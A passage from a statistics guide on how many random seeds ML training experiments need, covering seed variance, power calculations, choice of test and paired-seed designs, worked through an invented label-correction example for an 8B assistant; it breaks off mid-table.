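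The remaining studies cover different tasks. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models that use tools to answer questions about images, and *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) trained agents that research answers over many steps. *PRISM* (2026) is about designing teams of agents, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) is about models that improve without outside data, and *LODESTAR* (2026) is about choosing answers when some of the retrieved documents are misleading. *StudentSim* (2026) trained simulators of individual learners, including 30 chess players.

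Each figure below comes from three runs per recipe. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are multiplied by 100.

| Study | Outcome | Standard deviation across seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *StudentSim* | Average over 30 simulated chess players | 0.09 |
| *PRISM* | Average over benchmarks | At most 0.2 (up to 1.9 on one benchmark) |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | Average over benchmarks | 0.3 to 0.4 (up to 1.2 on one benchmark) |
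| Shan and colleagues | Average over six mathematics tests | 0.4 (1.2 on one test) |
| *LODESTAR* | Average over five question sets | 0.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy over 6,431 questions | 0.2 with one dataset, 1.1 with another |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy on 100 to 150 research tasks | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | Agreement with one political party | 1.2 to 7.6, depending on model and method |
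| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |
| *Why2Speak* | Dependence of decisions on written reasoning | 9.1 with one reward, 2.4 with another |

Some of this spread is due to chance. If ten teams each ran the same recipe three times, the largest of their ten standard deviations would typically be about six times the smallest. But the standard deviations in the table cover a hundredfold range, so most of the differences must be real.

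Averaging over benchmarks explains part of it. In the GRPO runs of Shan and colleagues, the six individual tests had standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.2 points. If the tests' results varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.34, close to the observed 0.40. The developer's endorsement rate is a single outcome, so its variation isn't reduced in this way.

Even within a single set of runs, the amount of variation depends on which outcome is measured. The three Greek models always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. In the three final-stage runs by Fu and colleagues, performance at answering questions correctly varied about three times as much as performance at judging which questions the model could answer.

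σ also depends on the algorithm, model and training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, whether DPO's lower seed variation carried over to a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether their result reflects their model's design, which uses only a few of its many specialised sub-networks for each piece of text. In *Why2Speak*, only the reward differed between the runs behind the 2.4-point and 9.1-point figures. The paper's p-values imply an evaluation error of roughly 2 points per run, and that error could account for nearly all of the 2.4 points but very little of the 9.1.

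The studies also differed in what they varied between runs. *PRISM* restarted every run from one checkpoint, while *StudentSim* retrained its whole pipeline. In *LODESTAR*, the seed changed only how training questions were grouped and ordered. Repeating a run with the same seed still changed the score by 0.1 points, because of something the seed doesn't control.

For these reasons, the developer shouldn't borrow σ from another setting. If the developer used the GRPO runs' σ of 0.4 points when the true value was 4, they would plan only a hundredth of the necessary runs. If they used 9.1, they would plan about five times as many as necessary.

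### Pooling across conditions

The developer can get a better estimate from the same number of runs of each recipe by combining several conditions. If condition j has kⱼ runs and a sample standard deviation sⱼ, the pooled estimate is

s²(pooled) = Σ(kⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(kⱼ − 1)

Comparing each score only with its own condition's average keeps differences between conditions from inflating the result. Three conditions with three independent runs each give 6 degrees of freedom, which lowers the upper limit from 6.3s to 2.2s. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* combines its three-seed figures across 11 data mixtures this way.

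Reusing the same seeds in every condition makes the gain smaller, because an unusual seed then affects all of them. With ρ = 0.6, as in the example, nine runs on three shared seeds give about 3.5 effective degrees of freedom for estimating σ, instead of 6.

Pooling also assumes that σ is the same in every condition. The runs of Hu and colleagues suggest that it may not be. Their standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.19 pool to 0.78, which is four times too high for one dataset and well short for the other if both figures are accurate. But three runs each are too few to establish that, since two recipes with the same σ would produce a ratio at least that large about 6% of the time. The developer can reasonably expect similar values, because the example's conditions differ only in their labels and a rate that falls from 30% to 25% still has plenty of room to vary. If correction brought the rate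 close to zero, σ would probably shrink too.

### The spread of late checkpoints

A single training run produces many checkpoints, and scoring the last few requires no further training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the spread in these checkpoints' scores could replace the spread between seeds. They pre-trained 1B models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and scored the checkpoints on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores by the mean of those scores.

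Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. The R², the share of the variation in one measure across benchmarks that the other accounts for, was 0.82 for seeds that changed the initial weights and 0.86 for seeds that changed the data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use checkpoint spread as a low-compute measure of noise when comparing benchmarks.

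That correlation doesn't justify replacing σ with checkpoint spread. R² ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if seeds varied three times as much as checkpoints on every benchmark. Test length could also produce much of the correlation, since shorter tests give noisier scores, which increases both spreads.

There is a more basic problem as well. The score of checkpoint t in run r can be written as

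Y(r, t) = μ + b(r) + w(r, t)

where μ is the recipe's average, b is the run's lasting deviation from it, and w is the wobble from one checkpoint to the next. The late checkpoints of one run all share the same b, so their spread reflects only w. A Greek run that had settled near 68.7 could have had very steady checkpoints, and they would have given no hint that other seeds reach 76. Many recipes also lower the learning rate towards zero at the end, which makes the last checkpoints almost identical whatever the seed variation is.

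The spread of scores across checkpoints can still help the developer choose between candidate outcomes. It also gives a rough lower bound on σ, because final scores include the wobble between checkpoints as well as each run's lasting deviation.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces how much the score fluctuates. Heineman and colleagues ranked pairs of training datasets by the scores of 60-million-parameter models and checked how often 1-billion-parameter models ranked them the same way. For the average of 30 tasks, agreement rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when they averaged checkpoints at both sizes. They note that this removes only one of many sources of noise.

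In the invented example, suppose 13 of the 16 units of variance are lasting deviation and 3 are wobble. Averaging five checkpoints with independent wobble lowers the variance to 13 + 3/5, or 13.6, and the standard deviation from 4.0 to 3.7. That reduction is worth some extra testing, but neighbouring checkpoints usually wobble together, so the real gain would be smaller. Averaging also slightly changes the outcome being measured, since users will only use the final checkpoint. The developer would have to commit to averaging in advance for every condition.

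### Occasional failed runs

All these formulas treat runs as draws from a single normal distribution. The Greek scores don't look normal, since two are near 76 and one is far below. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the low score as an occasional failure, perhaps one run in three, though three runs can't establish a rate. Their chi-square interval also assumes normal scores, so it is doubtful.

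Rare failures are harder to plan for. Suppose nine runs in ten have scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tenth scores 8 points lower. The overall σ is √(1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 8²), or 2.6 points. A pilot of ten runs has a 35% chance of containing no failures. Such a pilot would give an s of about 1 and an upper limit of about 1.8, well below the true σ. As long as no run fails, adding more runs narrows the interval but leaves it below the true σ.

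The developer should therefore investigate any outlier among the pilot scores. In the Greek case, the low run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, so part of the drop may have come from formatting rather than reasoning. If a run fails because a machine crashed, the developer can restart it with the same seed. A completed run with a bad score has to stay in, because changing the labels might itself make such runs more or less common, and dropping them would hide that effect. The developer should write down any rule for excluding runs before the main experiment starts, and base it on signs other than the outcome, such as an infinite training loss.

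### Planning with an upper limit

If the developer plans with s, the experiment will more often than not have less power than intended, because most small pilots underestimate σ. Planning with the upper end of the 95% interval is safe, but a tight budget rarely allows it. After five runs with an s of 4 points, the developer would have to assume a σ of 11.5 points and do about eight times as many runs as planning with s would require.

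A common compromise is a one-sided 80% limit:

σ(upper) = s × √[(k − 1) / χ²₀.₂₀]

If scores are normal, the true σ lies below the one-sided 80% upper confidence limit in four pilots out of five, and an experiment planned on that limit then has at least the planned power. For a pilot standard deviation s of 4 points, the limit is 8.5 after three runs, 6.2 after five and 5.2 after ten. Planning on these limits instead of on 4 points multiplies the number of runs needed by 4.5, 2.4 and 1.7, respectively.

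Going from three pilot runs to five is therefore worth the extra compute, especially when the additional two will count as baseline runs anyway. A developer with five runs and an s of 4 would do the power calculation for the main experiment twice, once with σ at 4 and once with σ at 6.2. If 24 runs are enough only at the lower value, the developer knows before using the rest of the budget that the experiment relies on σ being close to 4.

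## Calculating how many seeds are needed

Once the developer has a value for σ, a power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point effect. Suppose for now that each condition uses its own seeds. Sharing seeds between conditions changes the formula and usually lowers the number of runs needed.

### The formula

Take two conditions with n runs each, and suppose that run scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The difference between the averages therefore has a standard deviation, or standard error, of

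SE = σ√(2/n)

The test detects an effect when the observed difference is more than z(α) standard errors from zero, where α is the significance level, the false positive rate the developer accepts. At the usual α of 5%, counting false positives in both directions, z(α) is 1.96, because a normal variable lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time.

If the true effect has size Δ, the observed differences scatter around Δ instead of zero. For 80% power, 80% of them must fall beyond the cut-off. A normal variable exceeds the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. Call this second number z(power). Then

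Δ = [z(α) + z(power)] × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × {[z(α) + z(power)] × σ / Δ}²

With the usual values, the two z terms add up to 2.8, so n is about 16(σ/Δ)². For the developer, σ is 4 and Δ is 5, which gives 2 × (2.8 × 4/5)², or about 10 runs per condition.

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs needed, because the standard error has to shrink in proportion to Δ but falls only with the square root of n. Detecting a 2.5-point drop would take about 40 runs per condition. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise calculated that, for their Greek model, an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40 seeds per recipe, compared with 11 for 6.3 points. They used 90% power, which raises z(power) to 1.28 and the number of runs by a third.

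### Correcting for an estimated σ

The formula treats σ as known, but the test has to estimate it from the same runs. Student's t-test divides the observed difference by s√(2/n), where s is the pooled sample standard deviation:

t = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₂) / [s√(2/n)]

In a small sample, s is sometimes far too low by chance, which makes t large even when the labels have no effect. The cut-off must therefore be higher than 1.96. It comes from the t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.10 for ten runs per condition and 2.78 for three.

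When there is a true effect, t follows the noncentral t distribution. This is the distribution of

(Z + δ) / √(V/ν), with δ = (Δ/σ)√(n/2) and ν = 2n − 2

where Z is a standard normal variable and V is an independent chi-square variable with ν degrees of freedom. The power is the probability that this quantity lies beyond the cut-off. No simple formula gives n directly, so software tries successive values. In the example, ten runs per condition have 75% power, eleven just miss 80%, and twelve reach 83%. (Adding one run per condition to the answer from the simple formula usually gets close.)

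One comparison therefore uses all 24 runs in the budget and leaves none for the re-collected labels. If the developer instead gives each of the three conditions eight runs, the power to detect a 5-point difference between any two conditions is about 64%.

A one-sided test, which can detect only a drop, would need nine runs per condition instead of twelve. But it could not show that expert correction had made the assistant worse, which the developer would want to know.

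The same distribution gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed number of runs. This table uses a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Seeds per condition | Cut-off for t | Minimum detectable effect | Same, if σ were known | In the example (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.07σ | 2.29σ | 12.3 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.02σ | 1.77σ | 8.1 points |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.51σ | 1.40σ | 6.0 points |
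| 12 | 2.07 | 1.20σ | 1.14σ | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 2.02 | 0.91σ | 0.89σ | 3.6 points |

Simulations in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) agree with the top rows. Over 100,000 repetitions of each case, the t-test detected a 3σ difference 78.4% of the time with three observations per group, and a 2σ difference 79.0% of the time with five.

With three seeds, the developer can reliably detect only drops of 12 points or more, hardly better than the nearly 13 points for single runs under the 2σ rule. The extra runs mostly reduce the false positive rate, from about 16% to 5%, counting both apparent drops and apparent gains.

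Five seeds per condition is a common choice. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses five seeds and intervals based on the t distribution to test whether a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. With five seeds, a single comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 2σ or larger. The study relies more on whether the transfer recurs across many traits, tasks and models than on single comparisons.

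### Power analysis in deep reinforcement learning

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) brought this kind of planning to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error. An earlier review had found that every paper it examined used five seeds or fewer. Colas and colleagues opened by comparing what they presented as two algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031, even though both algorithms were the same code.

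Their procedure starts with a pilot that estimates the standard deviation of each algorithm's performance. The experimenter then calculates the probability of missing an effect for a range of effect sizes and sample sizes, and runs each algorithm with the smallest number of seeds that keeps this probability to no more than 20%. In their worked example, a pilot with five seeds per algorithm found a difference of 1,382 reward units and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. An experiment with five seeds per algorithm would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and one with ten would miss it 19% of the time. They ran ten seeds per algorithm and got p = 0.0037.

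Ten seeds is a little optimistic as a general answer. The calculation uses a one-sided test and shifts an ordinary t distribution instead of using the noncentral one. A two-sided test needs 13 runs per algorithm with the same inputs. The example also bases the number of seeds on the difference seen in the pilot, which is risky for the reasons given earlier.

Colas and colleagues also checked whether the tests' actual false positive rates matched the nominal 5%. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups of N runs, and tested for a difference between them. Because all the runs came from the same algorithm, any significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%, perhaps because the scores appeared to have two peaks. The rate for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs,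 was about 10%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

They also recommend a significance level below 5%, at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation requires. This is sound advice for experiments on small simulated robots, but 20 pilot runs would use most of the developer's budget, and a 1% significance level would raise the requirement from 12 runs per condition to 17.

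### Which standard deviation to use

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applied the same formula to language models trained on one or a few GPUs, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points. At 80% power, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per condition, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. The t correction adds one seed to each number. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in the field, which usually come from one to three seeds, would not hold up under this calculation.

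The σ in the formula must be the standard deviation across independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting three other standard deviations that an experimenter may have at hand. The table shows how using each one would change the developer's plan, given the uncorrected formula, a test of 2,000 prompts and the invented checkpoint wobble from earlier.

| Standard deviation of | Value in the example | Runs per condition the formula would give |
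|---|---|---|
| Scores across seeds | 4 points | 10 |
| Scores across late checkpoints of one run | 1.7 points | 2 |
| One model's score across possible sets of test prompts | 1.0 point | 1 |
| Single answers, scored 0 or 100 | 46 points | About 1,300 |

The last figure is for a different problem, detecting a 5-point gap between two finished models. It is roughly the number of prompts each model would have to answer, on separate tests.

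Verma also recommends lowering σ. In one comparison, models trained with their weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as models trained at the usual 16-bit precision, which cut the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. The developer could use this only by studying compressed training, where label correction might have a different effect. Verma later retracted an early claim that compression caused no loss of quality, because it came from a single seed.

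### Choosing a test

The number of runs also depends on the test. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's test does not assume that σ is the same in both conditions. With equal numbers of runs, both tests give the same t value, but Welch's test uses fewer degrees of freedom when the sample standard deviations differ, so its cut-off for significance is higher.

A permutation test, like the one on the Greek models, doesn't assume normal scores. The exact version calculates the difference between the group averages for every way of dividing the pooled scores into two groups of n. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the one observed. The Mann–Whitney test works similarly but uses only the ranks of the scores. The bootstrap draws new samples from each condition's runs, with replacement, and checks whether the middle 95% of the resulting differences includes zero.

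*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compared these tests by simulation. The table gives the percentage of experiments in which each test detected a true difference of 1σ between two normal distributions.

| Test | 3 runs per condition | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 15.5% | 28.4% | 56.0% |
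| Welch's t-test | 11.5% | 26.9% | 55.3% |
| Mann–Whitney | 0% | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Permutation | 25.1% | 29.5% | 55.6% |
| Bootstrap | 41.1% | 46.1% | 64.6% |

The bootstrap looks best only because it reports too many effects, including false ones. A small sample usually understates the spread of the runs, and the bootstrap, unlike the t distribution, doesn't widen the interval to compensate. With five runs per condition, its interval is about three-quarters as wide as it should be, which raises the false positive rate to roughly 12%. The 2019 paper advises against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

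Patterson and colleagues nevertheless recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, because it makes few assumptions about the distribution's shape. The disagreement matters little for retraining experiments. Patterson and colleagues generally consider about 30 runs, and say that five are almost never enough for strong claims.

An exact permutation test can't have the 25.1% false positive rate reported for three runs. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the observed division and its mirror image always count, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The simulated test probably left out divisions that tied with the observed one. The 2019 paper's advice never to use permutation tests with fewer than ten runs therefore seems to concern that implementation. If the labels have no effect on the scores, an exact test keeps the false positive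 rate at or below the chosen level for any number of runs. But it needs at least four runs per condition to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the lowest possible p-value is 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five.

Two recent studies ran into this limit. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three seeds each, and an exact Mann–Whitney test gave p = 0.10 on every metric. The paper notes that complete separation gives this p-value at that sample size, so it isn't evidence of no difference. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared training on an answer key written by a language model with training on a reference key. It started with three seeds per key, then added three more to get past the limit.

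The two tests give different results on their published scores. In the first three seeds, models trained on the language model's key gave valid answers 69%, 76% and 71% of the time, while those trained on the reference key all scored 91%. A permutation test on these six runs gives a p-value of 0.10, which a larger gap would not lower. Welch's test gives about 0.01 because it uses the size of the gap, but with so few runs it relies heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. With all six seeds per key, the two groups' scores still don't overlap, and the permutation test gives 0.002.

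Statisticians disagree about whether Welch's t-test should replace Student's as the default. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) argues that equal variances are rare in practice and that Student's test can be badly biased when variances differ. de Winter, in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"*, replies that two groups with equal means but different variances are often implausible. They are plausible in retraining experiments, where cleaner labels might make runs more consistent without changing their average.

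How much the choice between Welch's and Student's t-tests matters depends on the number of runs. In de Winter's simulations, with three observations per group and equal variances, Welch's test detected a 3σ difference 67.9% of the time and Student's test 78.4%. When one group's standard deviation was four times the other's, Student's false positive rate rose to 8.3%, while Welch's was 5.5%. With five observations per group and equal variances, the two tests had nearly the same power.

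Unequal group sizes can inflate false positives more than the choice between Student's and Welch's tests does. With five observations from a low-variance group and two from a high-variance group, Student's test gave 27.1% false positives and Welch's gave 10.4%. *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test* (Adusah and Brooks, 2011) found that Welch's test gave too many false positives at very small sample sizes even when all its assumptions held, especially when one group was much smaller than the other.

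The developer should therefore run both conditions the same number of times and use Welch's test, with an exact permutation test as a check. With twelve runs per condition, the two tests will usually lead to the same conclusion. With only three or four runs per condition, Student's test is better if there is good reason to expect equal variances.

### Skewed and two-peaked outcomes

When run scores are far from normal, the developer can estimate power by simulation:

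1. Write down a plausible distribution of baseline scores, using the pilot and any earlier runs of similar recipes.
2. Write down the distribution that the changed recipe would produce if it had the smallest effect that matters.
3. Draw n scores from each distribution, apply the planned test and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when the power is 80%.
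5. Use the baseline distribution for both conditions to check the false positive rate, then raise n until the power is high enough.

This procedure takes seconds on a laptop. Colas and colleagues used essentially the same one, shifting every score in one condition by the same amount. Under that assumption, the shape of the score distribution made little difference to power. With 20 runs per condition and an effect of 1σ, the t-test's power was 87.0% for normal scores, 86.8% for two-peaked scores and 87.6% for strongly skewed ones. When only one of the two distributions was skewed, the t-tests' false positive rate reached about 10%, and the Mann–Whitney test became less reliable as the number of runs grew.

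However, a change to the training data may alter the proportion of runs that succeed rather than shift every run equally. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer with 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

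*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a related result. Across ten seeds at each of five small model sizes, abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format consistently from the same 10% mix that produced split results in the smaller model. An 8B assistant that always starts from the same checkpoint may therefore be less prone to such splits, but the developer should still look for them in the pilot.

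The formula can be far off, as an invented variant of the example shows. Suppose four baseline runs in five have endorsement rates near 26%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the fifth ends up near 46%. The average is still 30%, but σ is now about 8 points. Expert correction prevents the runs near 46%, which lowers the average to 26%. With twelve runs per condition, a calculation that uses the correct means and variances but assumes normal scores gives Welch's test about 35% power. The actual power is just under 20%, because the test is rarely significant unless at least four of the twelve baseline runs end up near 46%.

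Patterson and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which about 5% of one reinforcement-learning algorithm's runs failed badly. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no failures. In their example of such a set, four of five common types of confidence interval missed the true average. The fifth made so few assumptions that it needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell two algorithms apart, while the bootstrap needed 30. Patterson and colleagues found no substitute for more runs.

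### Yes/no outcomes

Sometimes the outcome really is a yes/no result for each run, such as whether training collapsed. If the two conditions have true rates p₁ and p₂, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), and the formula becomes

n = [z(α) + z(power)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in the collapse rate from 20% to 5% would take more than 70 runs per condition. At the best pass mark discussed earlier, 27% of runs pass with the original labels and 73% with corrected ones, and the formula gives 14 runs per condition to detect that difference.

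Both figures are too low for a small experiment because the formula relies on a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test, a permutation test on counts, would need about 18 runs per condition in the pass-mark case. With twelve runs per condition, if one condition has no failures, the other must have at least five for the result to be significant. In the two-peaked example, that happens only 7% of the time, so counting failures has even less power than comparing averages.

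A condition without any successes can also be less conclusive than it looks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of models trained on random rewards, calculates what zero successes in eight runs implies. If the true success rate is p, the probability of eight failures is (1 − p)⁸. Setting that equal to 2.5% gives the upper end of a 95% interval:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.369

A recipe that works more than a third of the time could therefore fail eight times in a row. The same study warns against pooling outcomes from several checkpoints as if they shared one success rate.

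### How an error in σ affects the plan

Because n depends on σ², an estimate of σ that is 25% too high increases the number of runs by about half. In Colas and colleagues' example of an estimate that is too low, the true σ is 1 and the effect is 0.9, so 80% power requires 17 runs per condition. A five-run pilot could easily give an estimate of 0.6, which would reduce the plan to seven runs per condition. With their one-sided test, seven runs give slightly less than 50% power.

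The table shows what this means for the developer, who is looking for a 5-point effect with a two-sided test.

| True σ | Runs per condition for 80% power | Power with 12 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 7 | 97% |
| 4 points | 12 | 83% |
| 5 points | 17 | 65% |
| 6.2 points | 26 | 47% |
| 8 points | 42 | 31% |

The five-run pilot gives an upper limit of 6.2 points for σ. If σ is that high, comparing two sets of labels takes 52 runs, more than twice the budget of 24. With 24 runs, the developer would be slightly more likely to miss a real 5-point drop than to detect it.

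## Sharing seeds and data order across conditions

In the calculations so far, each condition had its own seeds. The developer could instead train all three conditions on the same seeds and compare them within each seed. Subtracting one condition's score from another's then removes the part of the seed's effect that both share. Statisticians call this a paired design, and people who run computer simulations call it common random numbers.

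### The variance of a paired difference

Let Y₁(s) be the endorsement rate with expert-corrected labels and seed s, and Y₀(s) the rate with the original labels and the same seed. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is ρσ₁σ₀. For D(s) = Y₁(s) − Y₀(s), this gives

Var(D) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

The average of D over n seeds has this variance divided by n. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the result for simulations with learning agents. Pairing affects only the precision of the average difference, not the quantity it estimates. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the one for independent seeds.

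If both conditions have the same σ, the variance of a single difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). For the developer, with σ at 4 and ρ at 0.6, the variance falls from 32 to 12.8 and the standard deviation from 5.7 to 3.6 points. Of each condition's variance of 16, 9.6 comes from effects that a seed has in both conditions and 6.4 from effects it has in only one. Subtraction cancels the 9.6 and leaves 6.4 from each condition.

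Sharma also expresses the gain as an effective number of runs. With equal spreads, r paired runs are as precise as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so the developer's 24 runs would be as precise as 60 independent runs. The gain is smaller when the spreads differ. If expert correction also halved σ to 2 points, pairing at the same ρ would cut the variance by 48% instead of 60%. Even with perfect correlation, each paired difference would have a variance of (σ₁ − σ₀)², because the same seed would move one condition further than the other.

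The number of seeds now depends on σ_D, the standard deviation of the differences:

n = {[z(α) + z(power)] × σ_D / Δ}²

This gives (2.8 × 3.6/5)², or about 4 seeds. The correction for estimating the spread matters more than before, since four seeds provide only four differences. Under the noncentral t distribution, six seeds give 78% power and seven give 87%. The developer therefore needs seven seeds, or 14 runs, to compare two sets of labels, compared with 24 runs using independent seeds.

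Eight shared seeds in all three conditions use exactly the 24 runs in the budget. The power to detect a 5-point difference between any two conditions is then 92%, compared with 64% for eight independent seeds per condition. (Making several comparisons at once reduces this somewhat.)

### What pairing costs

Two independent groups of n runs each give 2n − 2 degrees of freedom for estimating the standard deviation. A paired analysis uses the n differences, which give n − 1 degrees of freedom and therefore a higher critical value of t. Pairing increases power only if the reduction in standard deviation outweighs the higher critical value.

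For equal spreads, the 95% interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

- with independent seeds, t(2n − 2) × σ√(2/n)
- with paired seeds, t(n − 1) × σ√[2(1 − ρ)/n]

Here t(k) is the two-sided 5% cut-off with k degrees of freedom. The paired interval is narrower when √(1 − ρ) is less than t(2n − 2)/t(n − 1), which means

ρ > 1 − [t(2n − 2) / t(n − 1)]²

With three seeds, the cut-offs are 2.78 and 4.30, so ρ has to exceed 1 − (2.78/4.30)², or 0.58. The last two columns of the table give the minimum detectable effect in the example at 80% power.

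| Seeds per condition | Cut-off, independent | Cut-off, paired | Break-even ρ | Detectable effect, independent | Detectable effect, paired with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 | 12.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 8.1 points | 6.0 points |
| 8 | 2.14 | 2.36 | 0.18 | 6.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 5.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 12 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 4.8 points | 3.2 points |

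With three seeds, sharing them across conditions gains the developer almost nothing if the correlation ρ is 0.6. With two, ρ would have to exceed 0.89 for sharing to help. From about eight seeds on, even a weak correlation is enough, and wrongly assuming one does little harm. These break-even values assume that the estimated spreads equal the true ones, but comparing detectable effects instead of intervals gives nearly the same result (0.56 at three seeds).

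The design still depends heavily on ρ if the developer is counting on it to save runs:

| ρ | Standard deviation of a difference | Power with eight shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 6.4 points | 47% |
| 0 | 5.7 points | 58% |
| 0.3 | 4.7 points | 73% |
| 0.6 | 3.6 points | 92% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points | Over 99% |

You need a value for ρ to plan the experiment but not to analyze it, because the analysis uses the spread of the observed differences. A small pilot estimates ρ poorly. For example, a sample correlation of 0.6 from eight pairs has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

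### Correlations between conditions

Few studies report a seed correlation between two training recipes. Sharma's is the most thorough, though it uses a simulated economy, in which a learning algorithm sets tax policy for 100 households. Sharma compared governments that can also pay a universal basic income with governments that can't. Sharma trained both on the same 22 seeds, once for each of three goals, and calculated ρ for two outcomes.

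| Goal of the government | ρ for GDP | ρ for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Raise GDP and reduce inequality | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With the mixed goal, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, by 0.039 (paired 95% interval: 0.027 to 0.052). Treating the same 44 runs as independent gives a 95% interval from a drop of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, which would leave the direction of the effect uncertain.

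Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few broad tax regimes the government settles into, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. For a given seed, average GDP with and without the payment typically differed by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. Pairing works best in situations like this. But the seed also sets the simulated economy's starting conditions and random events, and sharing these may account for part of the correlation between the two governments' results. The developer's assistants all take the same test whatever their seed, so their correlation has to come from training.

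The language-model experiment in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) is a closer case. They trained a 51-million-parameter model from scratch in three versions, on eight seeds each. One version was unmodified, one removed a particular component from the output of each attention head (a part of the network that combines information from earlier text), and a control removed an arbitrary component. Within each seed, all three versions started with the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. The 24 runs cost $15.58.

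Removing the component lowered the prediction loss by 0.0029 nats, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0018 across the eight seeds. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0023. Basavaraj and Kumar don't report how much each version's loss varied between seeds, so their paper doesn't give ρ or show how much the pairing helped. They have published the records of the individual runs, which could be used to calculate ρ.

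They put the minimum detectable effect at 2.9 × σ_D/√n, or 0.0018 nats. With eight pairs, the correct multiplier from the noncentral t distribution is about 3.3, which raises the minimum to 0.0020 nats, still well below the effect they found.

For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the published figures allow a rough estimate. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, compared GRPO with VEPO, which is GRPO plus a term that rewards variety among correct answers. They trained both methods with seeds 0, 1 and 2 on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. They report the gain for each seed and the seed standard deviation for each method. Rearranging the variance formula then gives

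ρ = (σ₁² + σ₀² − σ_D²) / (2σ₁σ₀)

| Model | Seed standard deviation, GRPO | Seed standard deviation, VEPO | Gains from VEPO | σ_D | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
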